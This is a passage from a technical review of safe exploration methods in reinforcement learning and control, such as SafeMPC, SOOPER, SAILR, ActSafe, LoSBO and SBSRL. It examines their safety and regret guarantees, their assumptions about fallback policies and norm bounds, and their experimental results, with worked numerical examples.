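The controller will see each deviation and can correct it, but a plan of fixed actions doesn't account for this. Koller and colleagues therefore plan a feedback rule for each step. If the action is added to the state and the rule corrects half of every deviation, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to about 0.72. With the same model uncertainty, r then never exceeds 0.04, however long the plan is.

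The safety proof works by induction. The system starts in the safe set, and at every later step it has either a new plan or the remainder of an old one. Both end in the safe set if the model is calibrated, so with probability at least 1 − δ the system never violates a constraint, however long it runs. Like SafeMDP, the method certifies a way back before leaving, but its return plan must work for all plausible dynamics rather than for a known f.

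The user has to provide the safe set and a fallback policy that never lets the system leave it. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to find in general and suggest that methods for certifying regions of attraction could supply them. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the requirement by allowing the fallback policy to take the system outside the safe set as long as it never violates the constraints. For example, a self-driving car in the middle of its lane could briefly drift outside the safe set while staying in the lane.

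In the 2018 tests, SafeMPC explored the dynamics of a simulated inverted pendulum. It started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set and again used a fixed multiplier of 2. The first test allowed a reset to any state before each of 300 measurements. With T = 1, the learner could go only one step beyond the safe set and soon stopped gaining information. It did best with T = 4. With T = 5, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that few plans could be shown to end in the safe set.

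A horizon of four steps was also best in the second test, which ran for 200 steps without resets. In one variant, the learner also made a five-step plan only to gather information. This plan and the return plan shared only their first action. This variant gathered more information for every T above 1.

### Learning the dynamics without resets

SafeMPC guarantees safety but not complete exploration. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) guarantees both when the constraints are unknown, and demonstrates the method on a car model. However, the agent must know the dynamics exactly, because otherwise it may set out for an informative state and end up somewhere else.

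Prajapat and colleagues (2025) show that the agent learns something whether or not it ends up where it planned. It looks for a plan that is safe under all plausible dynamics and reaches a state where the model is very uncertain under at least one of them. If the agent ends up close to that state, it gets an informative measurement there. If it ends up far away, the prediction must have been wrong somewhere along the path, so the agent has already measured a place where the model was uncertain.

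For this argument to work, the uncertainty at the target must be large enough to allow for the error on the way there. To be sure of a measurement where the confidence interval is at least ε_c wide, the agent must aim for a state where its width is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + η)·Σₖ (L + L_w)ᵏ,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to H − 1 for a plan of H steps, η is the largest possible noise and L_w limits how fast the width changes between states. With L = 1.2, L_w = 0.1, ε_c = 0.01 and no noise, ε_d is 0.019 for 5 steps but 0.64 for 20. To bring the 20-step figure down to 0.019, ε_c would have to be about 0.0003. Since the bound on the number of planning rounds grows at least as fast as 1/ε_c², this alone would multiply it by more than 1,000. Noise of up to 0.01 would add another 0.63 to ε_d, which no amount of data could remove.

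The theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the system stays safe at all times and that exploration ends after finitely many rounds. By then, the agent has certified every policy that it can reach by gradually changing a certified policy and that returns to the safe set with a margin of ε. The certified version may include a short detour within the safe set. As in SafeOpt, the agent can't find safe policies that lie beyond a gap of unsafe ones. The safe set needs a fallback policy that works under all plausible dynamics. The agent must also be able to move between any two states in the safe set within a fixed time, much as SafeMDP requires a connected seed.

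SageDynX, a second algorithm from the same paper, learns only what it needs to collect reward. In each round, it computes the highest reward that any plausible dynamics would allow and the highest reward it can already guarantee with a certified policy. When the two are close enough, it stops exploring. Otherwise, it goes to an informative state and replans as soon as it has a useful measurement there. It always has a certified way back to the safe set but rarely needs it. The guarantee of nearly optimal reward covers only H steps, plus a short approach within the safe set, and requires an accurate model inside that set from the start.

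Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any such algorithm needs. For a common smooth kernel and n state variables, it grows as (log(1/ε))^(n/2)/ε², while SageDynX's upper bound grows as (log(1/ε))^(2n)/ε². They consider this a match up to logarithmic factors, but with n = 6 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor in the upper bound is about 900,000 times larger than the one in the lower bound. The lower bound also comes from a single-step problem, which is a bandit problem, so it doesn't show whether the exponential dependence on the horizon is avoidable.

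In simulated tests, SageDynX controlled a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. In both tasks, SageDynX's regret, averaged over ten runs, was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One didn't learn, and the other explored for the first 500 steps with the drone or 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control. To run this fast, the implementation tests each plan against a limited number of dynamics models sampled from the Gaussian process.

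### Safe exploration as an equilibrium

In all these methods, a better model lets the agent certify more states, and a larger certified set provides data for a better model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask where this process ends. Their uncertain model lists all the next states that are still possible for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the constraints and every possible next state can be paired with at least one action to form a pair that is also in the zone.

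Their algorithm, SEE, alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and trying every pair in that zone. It records the true results and removes possibilities outside the zone that would contradict the Lipschitz constant. Bıyık and colleagues used similar reasoning for deterministic MDPs. The model's lists can only shrink and the zone can only grow. Exploration reaches equilibrium when neither changes any more.

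Yang and colleagues use this description to prove that safe exploration needs some form of continuity. Once the agent has found the largest zone for its current model, the zone can grow only if the model becomes more precise outside it. All new data come from inside the zone, so they must also improve the model outside it, which requires continuity. Earlier work had already established how far safe exploration can go in two settings, although Yang and colleagues present the equilibrium as the first answer. SafeMDP's limit set R*_ε(S₀) describes the limit for known dynamics, and Berkenkamp and colleagues had described it for a given Lyapunov function. SEE needs neither known dynamics nor a given Lyapunov function, but it assumes that the agent can start from any state it chooses. This assumption restores the bandit's free choice of where to measure, which is why a feasible zone doesn't need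 a way back.

Finding every contradiction is NP-hard, so the practical version removes only those that it can detect by comparing pairs. It works with finitely many states and actions, which meant dividing continuous systems into grids for the tests:

| Task | State variables | Iterations | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point pushed along a line) | 2 | 8 | 100% |
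| Pendulum | 2 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 10 | 96% |

None of the runs violated a constraint. The equilibrium for the pendulum may be smaller than the true zone, or the approximation may have stopped exploration too early. The results also depend heavily on the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. For the double integrator, where the true value was 1.73, the algorithm still found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90 but found only 1% of it with 2.00. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because the algorithm could rule out the true next state.

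### Optimal regret in linear systems

Much stronger results are possible when the dynamics are linear. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ,

where the matrices A and B are unknown, wₜ is Gaussian noise and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and action. The learner controls this system for T steps without a reset. Its regret is its total cost minus the expected total cost of the best stable linear controller that satisfies the same constraints.

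Hutchinson and colleagues prove that regret over T steps grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, while the learner satisfies its constraints at every step. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, even without constraints. For systems with several state variables, the best earlier rate with constraints was T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the two rates give regret of 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier work assumed bounded noise and ruled out violations completely.

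The analysis uses the covariance of the state and action, which describes how widely they vary. A constraint on probability then becomes a simple limit on the covariance. For example, if a position is normally distributed around zero and may exceed 1 with a probability of at most 5%, its standard deviation must be at most 1/1.645, or about 0.61, so its variance must be at most 0.37.

The algorithm first chooses the covariance with the lowest cost under favourable assumptions about A and B, then mixes it with the covariance of a known safe controller until the result passes a pessimistic safety test. For example, if the pessimistic estimates of the variance are 0.5 for the optimistic choice and 0.2 for the safe controller, the optimistic choice can have a weight of up to 57%. This weight can increase as the estimates improve. Hutchinson and colleagues took the technique directly from work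 on bandits, where it is called scaled-back optimism. Because the constraint applies at every step, the algorithm also changes its target covariance slowly, so that the system has time to follow.

This approach avoids exponential error growth because the learner starts with a controller that stabilizes the system and satisfies the constraints with a margin. Under such a controller, the effect of a disturbance eventually dies out. The constraint limits the probability of a violation at each time step, not over the whole trajectory. With a limit of 5%, the theorem allows up to 50,000 violations on average in a million steps.

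## Replacing the safe seed with a fallback policy

Hutchinson and colleagues' learner starts from a safe controller, whereas SafeOpt starts from a seed of a few safe inputs and certifies their neighbours. In a large MDP, a few safe states are not enough to start from. A car described by four variables with 100 values each has 100 million states, and a list of ten safe ones gives no information about the states far from them. The list also contains no actions, so an agent that has left the listed states can't use it to get back.

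With a trusted fallback policy, the agent can try something new, as in GoSafe, and switch to the fallback while that policy still works. The agent no longer has to store the certified set as a list, because it can check before each action whether the fallback could still keep it safe afterwards.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a safe policy and switches to it during an episode to keep the expected total cost within a budget. OptPess-LP also starts from a safe policy but can switch only between episodes. SafeMPC needs a known safe set as well as a fallback policy.

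### When SOOPER hands over control

SOOPER learns a model of the dynamics from past episodes. For every state and action, the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. The set of plausible models contains all dynamics within β·σ of the model's prediction everywhere, in this episode and all earlier ones, so the set can only shrink. Before the first episode, the set represents what the user knows from a simulator or old data. The guarantees require a calibrated model.

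Ideally, SOOPER would compute the fallback policy's expected cost under the worst plausible model. Finding that model is intractable, so SOOPER predicts the cost with μ alone and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ·(c(sₖ, aₖ) + λ·‖σ(sₖ, aₖ)‖) ].

Here the agent takes action a in state s and follows the fallback policy from then on. Wendl and colleagues prove that Q is at least as high as the worst plausible cost if

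λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √n)·β/σ_w,

where n is the number of state variables, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel.

At step t, the exploring policy proposes an action aₜ. SOOPER allows it only if

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d,

where the cost so far is also discounted. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The rule as stated in the theorem describes a single step, but the proof keeps the fallback policy in control until the end of the episode.

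Suppose the cost budget is 25 and the agent has already used 18. If the discounted pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 5, the total is 23 and exploration continues. If the estimate is 9, the total is 27 and the fallback policy takes over. These estimates could differ even if the model predicts the same further cost of 4 on two roads, because the penalty might be 1 on the familiar road and 5 on the unfamiliar one. After more measurements on similar roads, the second penalty shrinks and the agent may continue exploring on the unfamiliar road too.

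SOOPER has to run this test before the action, while the fallback policy can still keep the total within the budget. The remainder of 9 belongs to the proposed action, which the agent now doesn't take. The test at the previous step already showed that handing over in the next state would keep the total below 25, on average over the noise, and each passed test gives the same guarantee for a handover one step later.

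Tracking the cost also solves the problem that led Sukhija and colleagues to exclude budgets from GoSafeOpt. SOOPER switches to the fallback policy while the cost so far plus that policy's expected cost is still below the budget.

### Planning in a model that ends at the handover

SOOPER trains its exploring policy in the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the handover rule would trigger. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's return from that state.

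Suppose a simulated car has collected a reward of 10 when the rule triggers, and the fallback policy would collect at least 20 more. The episode is worth 30. Training favours another route if it reaches the goal without a handover and collects 50, but if every other route collects less than 30, the agent does better by letting the fallback policy finish.

Ending an episode when the fallback policy takes over turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. When Wendl and colleagues trained without these early endings in simulated cart-pole and race-car tasks, costs stayed high because the agent had no signal that its actions were triggering the fallback policy. With the early endings, the agent relied on the fallback policy less and less. A variant that kept the handover rule but trained with a conventional CMDP algorithm learned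 more slowly and ended with a lower reward.

The agent also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. Visiting uncertain states can reveal better routes, and it reduces the penalty in Q, so the handover rule allows more actions later. SNO-MDP expands its certified set first and then collects reward, whereas SOOPER does both at once.

### Safety and regret

The safety theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. If a handover to the fallback policy occurs, the preceding test has bounded the expected total cost. If no handover occurs, the accumulated cost stays below the budget at every step, so the total does too.

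The λ in this theorem is very large. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, it is 5,940. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step then adds 594 to Q, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. To keep the penalty below 5, the uncertainty would have to be about 12,000 times smaller than the noise. Until it was that small, SOOPER would hand over to the fallback policy at the first step of every episode and behave much like OptPess-LP at the start of learning. In the experiments, the user chooses λ. Higher values made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently in the cart-pole task but reduced its reward.

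The second theorem bounds regret, which here is the best safe policy's expected reward minus SOOPER's, added up over all K episodes. The bound is of order

Γ^(7/2)·√K,

where Γ is the maximum information gain after about K·log K measurements. The proof divides the loss in each episode into two parts. The agent loses reward because pessimism would interrupt even the best policy, and because it plans with an imperfect model. Both losses shrink with the model's uncertainty along the paths that the agent takes.

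For the average regret to approach zero, Γ must grow more slowly than K^(1/7), which holds for very smooth kernels. Even then, the bound takes many episodes to become useful. With Γ = 10 and K = 1,000, the expression equals 100,000, or 100 per episode. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100 per episode.

The bound also hides a constant that depends on how randomly the fallback policy acts. The theorem requires a fallback policy that tries every permitted action with some probability, because its data must provide information about the actions the best policy would take. Let σ_a be the standard deviation of the fallback policy's actions. For a car with two controls, each between −1 and 1, the constant is above 10¹⁸ if σ_a = 0.3 but can be as low as 86 if σ_a = 1. However, a fallback policy that acts this randomly is less likely to be safe.

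Wendl and colleagues assume that the best policy's expected cost is below the budget, but their regret proof relies on the stronger assumption that there is still room in the budget for a handover, whatever has happened so far in the episode. Suppose the budget is 11, and the wind at the start determines whether the best policy's route costs 20 or nothing, each with a probability of 50%. The expected cost is 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint. But SOOPER tracks the actual cost of each episode, so in half of them it would hand over before the cost reached 11, even with a perfect model. Its regret would then never level off. However, tracking protects individual episodes better than a limit on the average does.

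### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained fallback policies in simulators with deliberately altered dynamics, then continued learning under the correct dynamics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also uses a fallback policy, and with two CMDP methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same policy and ran with five random seeds on each of five tasks. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. Its final reward was comparable to or higher than that of any other method that stayed within the budget.

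"Within the budget" here refers to an average, normally over 128 trajectories. The tests are stricter than the theorem because they don't discount costs. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for only 13% of its cost in the theorem but for all of it in the tests.

In further tests, the information available at the start was more limited:

| Test | Source of the fallback policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
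| Robot navigating around hazards | 2 million recorded transitions | Within budget, highest reward of the methods tested |
| Cart-pole seen through a camera | Simulator with altered dynamics | Within budget, nearly optimal reward |
| Real race car | Physics-based simulator | Within budget, about twice the fallback policy's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded transitions | Within budget, nearly optimal reward |

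In the camera task, the agent received three successive images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, which is far too many for the grids and lists of states used in earlier methods. SOOPER instead used a pretrained network to compress the images and learned the dynamics of the compressed version.

The race car was a remote-controlled model that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its actuators and position measurements both had delays. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within its budget. The team also repeated this experiment with five random seeds.

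These tests support the handover rule but do not test the theorem. The practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, and the resulting intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics.

### Other ways to supply the seed

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start from a set of policies whose expected cost is within the budget. They suggest obtaining it from a simulator or from demonstrations. ActSafe applies SafeOpt's certification rule to whole policies. A policy π joins the certified set if some certified policy π′ satisfies

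pessimistic cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where the distance D limits how much the difference between their actions can change the cost. This distance is very cautious. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy with a margin of 10 certifies only policies whose actions differ from its own by about 0.0001 at each step.

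ActSafe therefore has to expand its certified set many times. It first ignores the reward and runs the certified policies whose paths are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward. As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe, but they guarantee nearly optimal reward only after the first stage, during which the agent may perform arbitrarily badly. The bound on that stage's length grows with at least the sixth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by at least 64.

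The practical version leaves out the distance and accepts any policy that stays within the safety budget under all plausible models. With a Gaussian process, it explored a simulated pendulum for ten episodes without any unsafe behaviour, while a version without pessimism was unsafe. For control from camera images, As and colleagues considered it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network. As the seed, they used 200,000 steps of data that the agent collected beforehand without being penalized for unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of all the data, but on a real robot someone would have to supervise those steps.

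*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that limits the probability of entering a known set of unsafe states. The user supplies a fallback policy that is safe from the start state, along with an estimate of each action's risk. The fallback policy need not be safe from every state or earn much reward.

SAILR overrides an action if it is riskier than the fallback policy's choice by more than a threshold η. Smaller differences are allowed, but over a whole trajectory they can increase the risk of failure by up to η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, η must be no more than 0.0005 to keep this increase within 5 percentage points. SAILR would then reject an action that raises the risk from 2% under the fallback policy to 3%, since the difference is 0.01. Errors in the risk estimates add up in the same way, so an error of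 0.001 can weaken the guarantee by about 20 percentage points.

In a state where the fallback policy is certain to fail, SAILR lets the learner try any action, because none can be riskier than following the fallback, whereas SOOPER keeps the fallback policy in control.

SAILR also trains in a model that ends at an intervention, but it gives a fixed final reward of −1 instead of the fallback policy's value. The trained policy should therefore learn to avoid interventions, and the safety theorem covers its use without a fallback policy. The trained policy's reward may fall short of the best policy's by up to 2P/(1 − γ), plus the error from imperfect training, where P is the probability that SAILR would have overridden the best policy. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100 if P is 1%, but if P is 50% it is 100, and the bound guarantees nothing. Wagener and colleagues suggest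 refining the risk estimates with new data to reduce P, but Wendl and colleagues object that no formal conditions ensure that P will fall.

MASE, which Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes an emergency stop instead of a fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues write that MASE keeps every state safe with high probability, but only because the agent can effectively "stop time" in any state, an assumption they consider restrictive. If the agent can stop anywhere, it doesn't need a way back, and no state can be a trap. A warehouse robot may have something close to such a stop, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a fast car needs room to brake.

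Even where braking keeps a robot safe, it may not help the robot learn. In one of Wendl and colleagues' tests, a robot that had learned to reach a large goal had to reach a goal half the size. With a hand-written braking policy as its fallback, the robot stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER did with the earlier navigation policy as its fallback. Exploring policies trained from scratch didn't master the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

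| Algorithm | Seed and who supplies it | What the theory assumes about it | Is reward bounded during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Safe policies, from a simulator or demonstrations | At least one policy is within the budget | No, only after the first stage |
| SAILR | Fallback policy and risk estimates, from the user | The policy is safe from the start state, and the estimates are accurate or cautious | No, only for the final policy |
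| MASE | Emergency stop, built into the system | It works in every state | Presumably not, since Wendl and colleagues describe their own bound as new |
| SOOPER | Fallback policy, from a simulator or old data | Assumption 4, described below | Yes |

### Can anyone know that the fallback policy is safe?

SOOPER's theorems rest on what Wendl and colleagues call Assumption 4. It requires a fallback policy π̂ with the following properties:

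- **Randomness:** In every state, π̂ draws its action from a normal distribution with variance σ_a² > 0, restricted to the permitted actions and centred on one of them.
- **Budget:** From the start distribution, the expected cost of π̂ is at most d under every model in the initial plausible set.
- **Comparison:** Under the true dynamics, the expected cost of following π̂ from state s is no higher than that of following the best safe policy from s. This holds for all states s, with probability at least 1 − δ.

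A designer can ensure the randomness when building the policy. The budget condition is harder to ensure, but a simulator or old data can help check it. Wendl and colleagues cite a large literature on training policies for the worst case and use two such methods. To transfer a policy from a simulator, they vary the simulated dynamics at random and penalize actions whose results differ widely between the variants. When training on old data, they penalize actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

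Both methods work only if the initial set contains the true dynamics, and simulation can't confirm that it does. If real tyres slip more than any simulated variant allows, the fallback policy could exceed the budget in the first episode. The handover rule wouldn't necessarily detect the error, because it predicts costs with the same model.

Running the fallback policy on the real system would provide independent evidence. If the loss per episode can range from 0 to 100, about 600 episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 5 above the measured one. But the test may do harm. It also covers only states that the fallback policy reaches on its own, whereas the exploring policy may hand over control in very different ones.

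Recorded data don't remove the need for a first safe policy either. In the race-car experiment with 25,000 recorded transitions (about ten minutes of driving), the data came from running the policy from the simulator.

No simulator or dataset can directly verify the comparison condition, because it refers to the best safe policy under the true dynamics, which SOOPER is still trying to find, and covers every state, including unvisited ones. A cautious policy may well violate it. Suppose the best policy takes a corner at high speed at almost no cost, but the fallback policy has only driven slowly and would crash if it took over there. In that state, the fallback policy has a higher expected cost than the best policy.

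Wendl and colleagues respond that SOOPER then converges to the best policy it can safely reach with the given fallback policy. In the corner example, suppose the agent has used 5 of its budget of 25 and a crash would add 30. The handover rule stops the agent before the corner, even with a perfect model, so it never learns the fast line. This limit corresponds to SafeOpt's reachable set. The safety proof doesn't use the comparison condition, so violating that condition reduces reward but doesn't affect safety.

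The experiments address the assumption only indirectly. SOOPER stayed within the budget and reached nearly optimal reward with each of three fallback policies, which differed in how conservative they were. It also stayed safe when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, although the fallback policies had not been exposed to such disturbances before. They conclude that safety holds as long as the fallback policy is conservative enough, but users still have to determine whether a particular policy is.

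*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, no longer requires the user to supply a fallback policy. It assumes only that some policy stays within the budget, with a margin, under every model that the prior information allows. The algorithm looks for such a policy by enforcing the constraint on many randomly drawn models at once. The paper assumes nothing about how this policy compares with the best one.

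With four state variables, a norm bound of 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires almost 490,000 models, even if a random model has a 37% chance of coming close enough to the prior prediction in each variable. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. They also acknowledge that no policy can be certified as safe without any prior knowledge, and the user still has to supply a bound on how far the prior model may be from reality.

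## Confidence bounds in high dimensions

Vignola and colleagues ask the user to supply a norm bound on the prior model's error, the same kind of number as SafeOpt's B. Most of the theorems so far assume a calibrated model, and a Gaussian process's confidence intervals are only as trustworthy as this bound. Their width also depends on how much there is to learn about the unknown function, which increases quickly with the number of input dimensions.

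### Information gain

SafeOpt's interval multiplier includes the maximum information gain, the most that N measurements could reveal about the function:

γ_N = max ½·log det(I + K/λ).

K is the matrix of kernel values among the N inputs, λ is the noise variance, and the maximum runs over all choices of N inputs. Vignola and colleagues model dynamics with n state variables by using one Gaussian process per variable. Their interval multiplier is the same as SafeOpt's improved one with R = 1, except that n/δ replaces 1/δ:

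B + √(2(γ_N + 1 + ln(n/δ))).

Going from one predicted variable to ten adds only 2.3 to the sum under the root. Extra inputs increase the sum much more because they raise γ_N.

Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.1, as in the first SafeOpt example. A thousand measurements at a single input have an information gain of ½·ln(10,001), or about 4.6. If the thousand inputs are so far apart that their values are unrelated, each measurement contributes ½·ln(11), for a total of about 1,199. Most cases lie in between. As a rough model, divide each axis into 14 patches, as in the quadrotor test, and treat the function as constant within a patch and unrelated between patches. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and one predicted variable, a thousand measurements then give:

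| Inputs | Patches | Information gain | Interval multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 46 | 11 |
| 2 | 196 | 387 | 29 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 1,199 | 50 |
| 10 | 289 billion | 1,199 | 50 |

With three or more inputs, every measurement can go to a new patch, so the information gain γ grows in proportion to N and the multiplier in proportion to √N. Each new measurement narrows the interval in its own patch and widens it slightly everywhere else. SafeOpt's bound on the waiting time is useless in this phase, because the bound requires γ to grow more slowly than about √N.

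The growth slows once the measurements have filled the space, and how soon they do depends on the kernel. For p inputs and N measurements, the standard bounds are of order p·log N for a linear kernel and (log N)^(p+1) for the very smooth squared exponential kernel. For a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the bound is of order N^(p/(2ν+p)) up to logarithmic factors, where a higher ν means a smoother function.

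A power of log N eventually grows more slowly than N, but for ten inputs (log N)¹¹ exceeds N until N reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷. Vignola and colleagues can prove that learning ends after finitely many episodes only if γ_N grows more slowly than the cube root of N. For the Matérn kernel, the bound above means that ν must be larger than p. For a car with seven state variables and two controls, ν would have to exceed 9, but engineers usually choose 3/2 or 5/2.

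### When the norm bound is a guess

The information gain can be computed or bounded from the kernel, but B is a bound on the norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues looked for a way to derive it from the kind of knowledge an engineer has. The norm has many equivalent descriptions. Some approximate it from below using exact function values, so they give lower bounds, while a safety guarantee requires an upper bound. Others express it as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't produce a number. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has derived a concrete bound from prior knowledge.

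Trial and error can't fill the gap, because the safety requirement already applies to the first trial. To find out how the usual fixed multipliers perform, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one input with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the function everywhere. On average, the intervals failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was even larger, at 3,882, so the heuristic works well for some functions and badly for others, and a user can't tell beforehand which kind they have. (The measurements came from only a quarter of the range on which the team checked the intervals, so some of the failures may lie far from any data.)

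An interval can be wrong without leading to an unsafe evaluation. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with 20 evaluations per run, and gave it a correct Lipschitz constant:

| Version | Runs with an unsafe evaluation, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
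| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (exact) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (no norm bound) | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the recommended input gets from the safety threshold towards the true maximum. The column for the worst function matters most, since SafeOpt's safety guarantee covers every function that meets its assumptions. With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of runs on any one function should be unsafe. When the norm bound is four times too low, the average rate of unsafe runs looks acceptable, but the rate on the worst function is 13 times that limit.

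Choosing a very high B for safety is a problem too, because it can stop runs before they begin. A bound only twice the true norm stopped two thirds of them, and even the exact value stopped almost a third. These functions have a single input, which is the easiest case. A later paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a norm bound.

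### Using only a slope limit

LoSBO, the algorithm in the last row, takes the intervals out of the safety test. Fiedler and colleagues assume that the noise never exceeds a known number E. After measuring y at input x, LoSBO certifies every x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

With a measurement of 1.1, E = 0.3, L = 1 and h = 0, this rule certifies every point within a distance of 0.8 as safe. The proof replaces the lower confidence bound in SafeOpt's chain of inequalities with y − E, so the guarantee holds with certainty, not only with high probability. The Gaussian process now only helps choose where to measure, so users can tune its multiplier without affecting safety.

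LoSBO has no equivalent of SafeOpt's theorem about exploration. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck on some functions, though they never encountered one. It also can't average out noise by measuring repeatedly at the same input, and it excludes normally distributed noise, which is unbounded. LoSBO's success in the table depends on L, which the team calculated from the true function and then raised by 10%. A real user would have to guess it. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a limit on slope much better than an RKHS norm, and Murali and colleagues relied on the same argument when they dropped the norm bound for their grid worlds.

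With a slope limit, the certified radius is the same in any number of dimensions, but a ball of that radius covers less of the space as dimensions are added. A ball of radius 0.25 fills half of a unit interval, 20% of a unit square and about 0.0002% of a ten-dimensional unit cube. Fiedler and colleagues developed a version that searches inside these balls directly instead of on a grid, and they ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs. This removes the computational obstacle, but the learner still has to take enough measurements for the balls to reach the optimum.

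### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to learn B during the optimization. *PACSBO* (2024), an early attempt, gave a statistical guarantee for the norm estimate but not for the safety of the algorithm that used it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) added the safety proof.

The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and calculates the norm of each. It can discard roughly the 78 largest norms and uses the next one as B, or a neural network's estimate if that is higher. As measurements accumulate, the random functions vary less and the estimate gets tighter. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. The 0.9 allows for an estimate of B that is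 too low.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with known norms, and it was too low for two of them. That error rate is well within the guarantee, but they had built the test functions in much the same way as the algorithm builds its random ones. The theorem requires this match because it assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the random norms. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that the true function comes from, and that their assumption amounts to a prior on that function. Users no longer have to guess the norm, but they do have to trust the algorithm's method of generating random functions.

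The algorithm also divides the space into small cubes around past measurements and estimates the function's norm separately in each. A function may be steep only in unsafe regions, so the local norms can be much smaller than the global one. Each cube also has its own grid, which makes a fine grid computationally feasible in more dimensions.

In six simulated control tasks, the team trained policies in one version of a simulator and corrected them in an altered version by adding a constant offset to each action. The offsets had between one and eight components, far fewer than the number of parameters in the policy networks. The new algorithm stayed safe and improved the reward in every task. SafeOpt with a low norm bound often violated the constraint, for example by crashing a lunar lander, and with a high bound it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early. In the tasks with six and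 eight components, it made little progress even with the low bound because its grid was too coarse. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm tuned two controller parameters over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

### Sampling whole models of the dynamics

The methods in the previous two sections learn the dynamics, which avoids a search over policy parameters but requires confidence intervals that hold for every state and action. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, checks each policy against M random plausible models instead of searching for the worst one.

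Before learning, SBSRL draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process prior. In each episode it clips these functions so that they stay inside the current confidence intervals, then runs the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

- Its expected cost is at most d − Δ in every one of the M models, where Δ is a small safety allowance.
- The model's uncertainty along the predicted path adds up to at least a set amount, so that the episode is informative.

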